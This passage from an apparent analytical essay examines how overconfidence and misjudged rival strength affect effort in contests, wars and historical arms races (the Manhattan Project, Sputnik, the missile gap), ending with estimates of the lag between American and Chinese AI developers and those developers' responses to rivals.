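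The lottery contest shows the same contrast. Suppose two siblings both have a cost of 1, but the sister thinks her own cost is 1/2. She then does 4/9 of a unit of work, nearly twice the correct amount of 1/4, and if her brother responds optimally, total effort rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If instead she knows her own cost but thinks her brother's is 2, she does only 2/9. Both mistakes make her think she is twice as strong as he is, but the first raises her effort and the second lowers it. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) calls these two ways of modelling overconfidence equivalent, but they produce different levels of effort.

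The effect of overconfidence depends on whether the overconfident sister sticks to a plan of work or to a budget. She expects to spend 2/9 of the prize on 4/9 of a unit of work. If she finishes the work, she spends twice as much as she planned. If she stops when the money runs out, she has done only 2/9 of a unit. Similarly, a laboratory that overrates its researchers will work harder than a well-informed one if it promises results by a date, and less hard if it has a fixed budget.

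Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst (2011), in *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests*, studied a player who underestimates her cost of effort and an unbiased rival who responds by trying less hard. She does better than he does, and moderate overconfidence can also raise her own payoff. In a lottery contest, it does so only if she is already the favourite. For example, if her true cost is 1 and her rival's is 1.5, believing that her cost is 0.5 raises her payoff from 0.36 to 0.375. If both true costs are 1, the same mistake lowers her payoff from 0.25 to 0.22 and her rival's from 0.25 to 0.11.

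In Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's model, an overconfident player thinks that each unit of her effort counts as λ units, where λ is greater than 1. They argue that political leaders and managers usually know what is at stake and what effort costs, but overrate their chances of winning. In *Perception Bias in Tullock Contests*, Lien, Zhao and Zheng used the same specification for a contest between a biased player and an unbiased player of equal strength. They proved that both players' efforts are highest when there is no bias.

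If both siblings are biased, the one who believes they are more evenly matched works harder. Suppose they are equally able and the brother counts each of his days as two. His sister works more than he does if she counts each of hers as between half a day and two days, and less if she is outside that range. This fits the general result in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) that a player with intermediate confidence exerts more effort than the rival, while a player with low or high confidence exerts less.

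### More than two competitors

With many equal competitors, each has a small chance of winning, and overconfidence brings the chance she expects closer to one half. In the lottery contest, each of n competitors who overrate their effort by a factor λ exerts

λ(n − 1)/(λ + n − 1)²

of the prize. Effort therefore rises with overconfidence as long as λ is below n − 1. The table shows total effort for a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort.

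| Competitors | Correct beliefs | Each counts her effort double | Each counts it triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 44.4 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 75 | 72 |
| 5 | 80 | 111.1 | 122.4 |
| 10 | 90 | 148.8 | 187.5 |

The parity rule for two players is thus a special case of a rule about even chances. Five mildly overconfident competitors can together spend more than the prize is worth, which never happens in equilibrium when beliefs are correct. But the table implies that this kind of overconfidence would make two players spend less, so it can't explain why people overspend in two-player laboratory contests.

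Overconfidence also attracts more competitors. Suppose the prize is 100 and anyone who stays out earns 4 elsewhere. If beliefs are correct, five people enter and each expects to gain 4. If everyone wrongly believes her own effort counts double, nine enter. Each spends 16 and expects to gain 4, but loses 4.9 on average. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris proved that overconfidence always increases entry, even when it raises spending in the contest.

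Overconfident entrants can drive out people who judge themselves correctly. When five overconfident competitors together spend 111 on a prize of 100, a sixth with correct beliefs does best to stay out. The remaining competitors would then all be overconfident, even if most of the people who considered entering were not. If the bias is very strong, the overconfident competitors spend less, and it becomes worthwhile for others to compete again.

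### Staying in too long

In a race that lasts for years, an overconfident competitor may also carry on after others would have quit. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) models a large population of innovators whose projects get better or worse at random. An innovator can always fall back on the best version she has found, and cares about its quality and how it ranks against the others. No project tends to improve, but each innovator thinks hers does. She knows the others are just as confident about their own projects and thinks they are wrong.

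Each innovator quits when her project has fallen far enough below its best version. For someone who ignores rank, that distance is

σ²·ln(c/(c − μ))/(2μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of a year's change, c the yearly cost and μ the yearly improvement she wrongly expects. Suppose σ is 20 and c is 10.

| Yearly improvement she expects | Fall she tolerates | Average years of work | Average value of best version | Average gain after costs |
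|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 27.7 | 1.9 | 27.7 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 40.2 | 4.0 | 40.2 | −0.2 |

The most optimistic innovators make discoveries twice as good as those of realistic ones but gain nothing from them. Howes and colleagues proved that when rank matters too, more optimism still leads to better discoveries but makes them more unequal, because the extra persistence helps most at the top. They also found that countries with more entrepreneurs are more unequal. The share of people who say they are able to start a business was the best predictor of entrepreneurship they found, while measures of risk tolerance explained little. These correlations could also arise because people gain confidence by running businesses.

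### Mistaken beliefs about a rival whose ability is hidden

*Confidence Management in Tournaments* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2020) combines biased beliefs with private information. An established employee of known ability competes for a promotion with a new hire whose ability is either low or high, and only the new hire knows which. The established employee misjudges the odds that the new hire's ability is high, and both sides know that she and the firm disagree about those odds.

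In the earlier example, the sister's value for the house is known, and the brother's is 25 or 100 with equal probability. Her effort depends on what she believes these odds to be, even if she is wrong, and he responds to her effort.

| Sister's value | She thinks he is strong with chance 25% | 50% (correct) | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 18.4 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 100 | 30.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

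The table gives average total effort in days. Overconfidence raises total effort when the sister's value is 30, because she is the underdog, and underconfidence raises it when her value is 100, because she is the favourite. Deng and colleagues proved that the effect switches at the threshold from Zhang and Zhou's disclosure rule, which is 50 here. They conclude that a manager who wants effort should sometimes leave an employee's mistaken belief uncorrected.

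Bias can also change when the judge should disclose the brother's value. If the sister is overconfident, it is still best to reveal it only when she is the favourite, but strong underconfidence reverses this rule. If she is the favourite but thinks the chance that her brother is strong is above 83 per cent, her fear makes her work harder than she would if she knew his value, so the judge should say nothing. If she is the underdog and thinks that chance is above 77 per cent, learning his value would encourage her on average, so the judge should reveal it.

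Winning may do little to correct a competitor's bias. In *Success Learning and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests* (2026), an overconfident newcomer and the rival he meets in the final both revise their estimates of his ability after he wins a semifinal. Suppose the true chance that he is able is 50 per cent, but he thinks it is 70 per cent. Suppose also that able newcomers win 60 per cent of semifinals and others win 40 per cent. After he wins, his rival's estimate is 60 per cent and his own is 78 per cent, so the gap between them has narrowed only from 20 percentage points to 18.

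### Evidence on what competitors believe

In 1999 Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had people choose whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of firms. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and every entrant beyond the market's capacity lost $10, so entrants as a group lost money if they exceeded capacity by more than five. More people entered when their rank depended on skill than when it depended on luck. Entry was highest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. Schüßler (2018), in *The Influence of Overconfidence and Competition Neglect on Entry into Competition*, tried to separate this neglect from overconfidence. She gave some participants detailed feedback on their performance, and varied whether they would face everyone or only others who had chosen to compete.

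People sometimes underrate themselves relative to their rivals. In 2007 Don Moore and Daylian Cain ran a similar entry experiment with easy and hard quizzes. People thought they were better than their rivals at easy quizzes and worse at hard ones, and they entered more readily when the quiz was easy. One explanation is that people know more about themselves than about others. Suppose everyone expects scores of about 60, but the quiz is so hard that nearly everyone scores 30. Each person knows her own score and reasonably guesses that the others scored between 30 and 60, so she thinks she did worse than they did.

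If this also happens in research, teams working on a hard new problem will tend to think they are behind, and teams working on a routine one will tend to think they are ahead. In a lottery contest between equals, both mistakes reduce effort by the same amount. If both competitors misjudge their relative strength by a factor of two, in either direction, each puts in effort worth 2/9 of the prize instead of 1/4.

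Experience reduces bias only if competitors get clear information about their ability. In 2010 Young Joon Park and Luís Santos-Pinto asked players at poker and chess tournaments to forecast how they would place. Both groups overrated themselves. The poker players' forecasts were no better than random guesses, but the chess players' forecasts were informed, and stronger chess players forecast better than weaker ones. Chess players get clearer information about their ability because chess involves less luck than poker and its players have ratings.

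Most of the models assume rivals know about a competitor's bias. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris cite evidence for and against this. In surveys and field experiments, financial managers and internet businesspeople recognised that others tended to be overconfident but did not recognise their own overconfidence. In a laboratory experiment by Sandra Ludwig and Julia Nafziger, however, most participants thought other people were unbiased.

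A competitor may also be wrong about how a rival will react to being weaker. In theory, a favourite eases off because she expects the underdog to do so. Brox and Goller (2024) tested this in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* with 4,776 professional darts matches, where each player's performance is easy to measure and the opponent can't interfere with it. The two players in a match typically differed by about 5 points in average score per three darts. When the gap in ability widened by one standard deviation, the underdog's average fell by about 0.75 points, as theory predicts, but the favourite's rose by about 0.3 points instead of falling.

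Brox and Goller doubt that favourites improved because they misjudged how hard underdogs would try. Failing to foresee that underdogs will ease off would explain only steady performance. To improve, favourites would have to expect underdogs to try harder, which Brox and Goller think unlikely. They find it more plausible that favourites choke under the pressure of a close match, or fear the embarrassment of losing to a much weaker player. The favourite's chance of winning also rose faster with the gap in ability than bookmakers' odds implied, so the betting market may have underrated these reactions.

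### A misjudged lead in a dangerous race

In the dangerous race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can increase the risk of disaster by either overestimating or underestimating its lead. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.4. If the leader knows this, it keeps a safety level of 0.4, the highest it can keep without tempting the second team to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

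If the leader underestimates its lead, as governments have sometimes done in weapons races, and thinks it is only 0.2 ahead, it keeps a safety level of 0.2. It still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If it thinks it is 0.6 ahead, it keeps a safety level of 0.6. A second team that knows the true gap can then overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which again makes the chance of disaster about 80 per cent. An overconfident leader is therefore more careful, but it gives a reckless rival the chance to win.

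### Mutual optimism and war

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973 that wars begin when both sides are optimistic about winning. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 5. If each puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, each expects 65 from fighting, and no division of the territory can satisfy both. On this account, war becomes unavoidable when the two estimates add up to more than 110 per cent.

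In 2007 the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* that mutual optimism can't cause war between rational states that start from the same prior beliefs, if either can settle instead of fighting. Suppose each state is strong or weak with equal probability and knows only its own strength. A strong state beats a weak one 90 per cent of the time, equals have even chances, and a settlement gives each side 50 out of 100. A strong state puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, so it seems to gain from fighting. But a weak rival would settle, so any rival willing to fight must also be strong. War against a strong rival is worth only 45 after the cost of fighting, so the strong state should settle too.

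Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, that states usually can't secure peace on their own. In the standard model of crisis bargaining, one state makes a demand and the other can reject it and fight. Suppose the first state is known to be strong. If it demands 55 out of 100, even a strong rival will accept the remaining 45. Only a weak rival will accept a demand for 95, but the first state gets 70 on average by making that demand, so it does, and it has to fight if the rival is strong. In that case, the first state puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent while the rival knows its own chance is 50 per cent, so together they are too optimistic for any settlement.

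Once the rival rejects the demand, the first state learns that the rival is strong, and the first state would then gladly accept 55. But if it always lowered its demand after a rejection, weak rivals would reject the demand too. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether one side can stop a war alone, and a state that expects an attack usually can't.

Both arguments concern rational states that are uncertain but not overconfident. Overconfident states can go to war even under Fey and Ramsay's rules. Suppose two strong states each think they would win 70 per cent of the time against another strong state, and each thinks the other's confidence is misplaced. The rival's willingness to fight then does not lower either state's estimate of its chances, and each prefers a war it values at 65 to a settlement worth 50. In the bargaining example, a strong state could prevent the war by proving its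 strength, because its rival would then demand only 55. Such proof would not prevent a war between two overconfident states, because each already knows that the other is strong.

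## Misjudged rivals in past weapons and technology races

Governments have often misjudged a rival's progress, and declassified records show by how much. In three American cases, from the atomic bomb to the missile race, the records also show what the government did once it learned the truth.

### The race against a German atomic bomb

The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, firmly believed for most of the Second World War that they were racing Germany, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. Houghton's dissertation on atomic intelligence adds that Americans thought the German project was significantly ahead. But according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial programme.

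The Americans knew that Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, was working for Germany, but they heard little else. The lack of news could mean that Germany had no bomb project or that it was hiding one well. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that the Americans were hiding a bomb project, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

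The Americans sent a scientific team, the Alsos Mission, into Europe with the advancing troops to find out how far Germany had got with atomic weapons. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later wrote that papers seized at Strasbourg in November 1944 proved that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* also quotes him as saying that this was eight months before the first American test. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the Americans were not certain until the spring of 1945.

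The Manhattan Project did not slow down after the news that Germany had no atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned that Germany had no bomb.

Fear of Germany explains the start of the Manhattan Project much better than its continuation. The United States was still at war with Japan, and planners had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. The government had spent most of the project's $2 billion cost, and some officials already had the Soviet Union in mind. In most contest models, a competitor whose only rival drops out can cut back to a token effort and still win the prize, but the United States still had to build the bomb to get any use from it.

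Emery-Xu and colleagues present the Manhattan Project as a case in which uncertainty about a rival led a state to favour speed over safety. Part of their evidence is Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. They say the remark comes from a letter to President Roosevelt, but their source is a 1947 *Newsweek* article, published two years after Roosevelt died. Einstein had urged Roosevelt to support the research but did not work on the bomb, so his remark concerns the decision to start the project.

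Their other evidence is that the government tested the bomb despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they also say the team had shown this to be improbable. The date of the test, 16 July 1945, is a better example of haste. Germany had been out of the war for two months, but President Truman wanted a result in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which opened the next day. Fallout drifted over ranches whose occupants the army had neither warned nor evacuated.

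After overestimating Germany's progress toward a bomb, the Americans underestimated the Soviet Union's. Houghton notes that the first Soviet bomb, in August 1949, came almost four years sooner than American experts had expected. Five months later, Truman announced that work on a hydrogen bomb would go ahead. The Soviet test sped up American work, although the earlier discovery that Germany was far behind had not slowed it.

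### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that this surprised American policymakers because they had underestimated Soviet progress. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, dispute that the launch was a surprise. The CIA had published two estimates of when a Soviet satellite might fly, and Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster recalled that the president had been worrying about one for at least three years. Eisenhower's concern was what the launch implied about Soviet missiles.

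Most of the public had assumed that the United States was ahead, and it was closer to launching a satellite than it appeared. In September 1956 an army rocket had flown high and fast enough that, with a live final stage, it could probably have put a satellite into orbit. But the government had given the job to a separate project, Vanguard, partly to keep the satellite apart from its military missiles. Vanguard's first attempt exploded on the launch pad in December 1957. The army then launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958, less than three months after it got permission.

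Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* lists the wider reactions to the Soviet satellites and missile tests of 1957: new science and engineering programmes, financial help for students, and new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. The first two responded to a real Soviet achievement. The weapons programmes were based on the further inference that a country able to launch Sputnik would soon have many missiles. This turned out to be wrong, because the rocket that launched Sputnik was too cumbersome to make a good weapon.

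### The missile gap

The rocket that launched Sputnik was the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which Americans called the SS-6. After its first successful test in August 1957, American intelligence agencies moved their forecast of the first Soviet ICBM force, of up to ten prototypes, from 1960–61 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. In December 1957 the CIA (1957) judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after fielding that first force and 500 within two or three years of fielding it, which would have been between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

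In February 1960 the agencies approved a lower estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, but it was still far too high. The table compares its forecasts and the Air Force's higher ones with the number of launchers that analysts later established, as reported in Bird and Bird's collection.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
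|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts had not seen these missiles. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* on the subject from 1960, an exhaustive search had found no operational launch site beyond the test range. The agencies inferred that mass production was under way from the tests' success and the time that had passed since the first ones. A firm reasons the same way when it hears nothing from a hidden rival and concludes that the rival must be nearly finished. The inference was wrong because Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few SS-6s and wait for a smaller missile.

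Some evidence correctly suggested that the Soviet Union was not rushing to build a large missile force. An expert panel had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test flights by mid-1959 but counted 25, so it dropped the idea that the Soviets had a crash programme. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of work on that scale. But spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the missiles could have been in the rest.

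Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. American interests also played a part. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, made the highest forecasts, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest. In the 1960 election campaign, John Kennedy blamed the Eisenhower administration for the gap. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concludes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and gives more weight to the impression Soviet missile and space successes had made on everyone involved.

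U.S. intelligence corrected its overestimate of the Soviet long-range missile force in stages. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights had. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing about his missile force. That June the agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers. In September, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented, maintaining that there were about 50.

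By then the agencies had good coverage of just over half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be. That was enough to rule out a large force, which settled the political question long before anyone knew the exact number. If twelve missile complexes were scattered at random, a search of half the area would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of missing all of them, compared with 1 in 2 for a single complex.

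The discovery had little effect on American plans. According to an unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare, a weak source, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen asked whether the planned force rested on an exaggerated estimate, but officials still set the number of ICBMs at 1,200 in November 1961. The United States eventually deployed 1,054. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw the build-up, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. His statement supports the view that mistaken beliefs drove the race, but it also gave him a convenient explanation for the build-up. Rivalry between the services and the fear of looking weak would also have encouraged a larger arsenal.

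The agencies then made the opposite error. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, in their 1960s forecasts they underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

### A table of four races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model of dangerous races with four historical cases. In each, they ask how much risk the lagging state took.

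| What states know about each other | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities are private | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the ICBM race |
| Capabilities are public | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The idea is that a weak state takes risks when it doesn't know how strong its rivals are, but gives up or acts cautiously when it can see that it is far behind. A state nearly equal to its rivals takes risks when it knows their strength.

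The two high-risk cases are hard to separate. An SS-6 launched Sputnik, both became publicly known within two months, and the United States responded to them with many of the same programmes. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues classify one as a race with public capabilities and a small gap, and the other as a race with private capabilities and a large gap. In their model, states with private information are simply uncertain, whereas the United States in the ICBM race had a detailed but wrong estimate. It was ahead in deployed missiles for most of the time it thought it was behind.

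The paper's evidence of risk in the ICBM race is the number of missiles the United States built. In the model, however, risk means the chance of an accident from neglected precautions, and a country can build more missiles without neglecting precautions. For the space race, the paper cites the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, long after the race to the Moon was over.

A better example is the explosion of a new Soviet ICBM on its launch pad in October 1960. Engineers were repairing the fuelled missile under pressure to launch before the anniversary of the revolution, and around a hundred people died. The Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had and knew a good deal about the American programme, which was far less secret. The accident fits the model's general claim that rivals trade safety for speed, but the Soviet side made that trade.

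Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American build-up. Something close to this happened in the autumn of 1961, when American officials learned how few missiles the Soviet Union had and said so publicly. The build-up continued, and the Soviet Union, now publicly far behind, did not become more cautious. In 1962 it sent medium-range missiles, of which it had plenty, to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much Khrushchev wanted to correct the imbalance and how much he wanted to protect Cuba.

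#### South Africa

South Africa's first nuclear weapon, assembled in 1979, was a gun-type fission bomb, the simple design that the United States used at Hiroshima. Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly call it thermonuclear. The five weapons that followed were also gun-type fission bombs. South African scientists studied thermonuclear designs but never built one. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the six weapons in 1993, after South Africa had dismantled them, and international inspectors then checked the programme's records.

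The correction matters for the table because South Africa, with a few simple fission bombs, was far behind the two superpowers, which had tens of thousands of warheads. The case therefore belongs in the column for large gaps, where the model predicts high risk under private information. South Africa's secrecy was also incomplete. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, Moscow alerted Washington, and foreign pressure made South Africa call off the test.

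None of South Africa's neighbours was racing it to build a bomb, and South Africa's government worried mainly about Soviet and Cuban forces in the region. It gave up its nuclear weapons as those forces withdrew and white rule approached its end. These circumstances explain the absence of a race at least as well as the secrecy of its capabilities does.

#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members promise not to build nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Most of those members never had a weapons programme, so they were not competitors who chose to be careful. In the model, by contrast, every state is in the race and can choose only how much safety to keep. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention technology transfers and the threat of retaliation as reasons for restraint, and neither depends on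 knowing one's position in the race.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons need to know whether other such members are cheating. That information is not public, although the stockpiles of most nuclear powers are known. Kaplow argued in 2022 that states comply with the treaty only as long as others do, that they are often unsure whether others are complying, and that the treaty's track record helps them judge. Iraq, a member, ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only in 1991.

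Argentina and Brazil, two of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, were suspicious of each other's nuclear programmes. Each worried mainly about a neighbour of similar strength, and they ended that worry by agreeing in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities. They joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only later, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Their case is evidence for the value of checking a rival's conduct, but poor evidence that a wide gap between rivals makes states careful.

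### How far apart AI developers are

Estimates of the lag between American and Chinese AI developers published in the first half of 2026 ranged from three to eight months. In January the research organisation Epoch AI compared when American and Chinese models reached the same scores on an index that combines many tests. It estimated that the lag since 2023 had averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. In April the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model trailed the best models by three to six months. Soon afterwards the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, put the same model about eight months behind. Some of its tests used unpublished questions, which are harder for developers to train for.

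Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 made the gap look smaller still. It reported that in March the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. That percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. The lead was about 40 points, which implies that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

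DeepSeek had a reason to appear close to the leaders, and the American evaluators work for a government that promotes American AI. In 1960 the armed services also had something to gain from their forecasts, including the Army and Navy, which came closest to the truth. Knowing who benefits from an estimate therefore does not show which estimate is right.

These estimates compare released models, but rivals also want to know about unreleased ones. Suppose an American company keeps a model for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company keeps an equally good one for only one month. If the releases are seven months apart, the models were finished ten months apart. A past lag can also mislead about who will lead later. The Soviet Union went from four launchers to having the larger force in nine years.

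AI developers have responded openly to rivals' launches. After DeepSeek's R1 model attracted wide attention in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring forward some releases. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, news organisations reported that he had declared a "code red" and postponed other projects to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 also allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It first had to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. That check matters because such a rule makes one company's precautions depend on what it believes about another.

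The US government has made its policy less dependent on the size of its technological lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the country had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now had to keep as large a lead as possible. The following month the government restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Under such a policy, the US has reason to speed up if it estimates that China is closer than expected, but no reason to slow down if it estimates that China is further behind.
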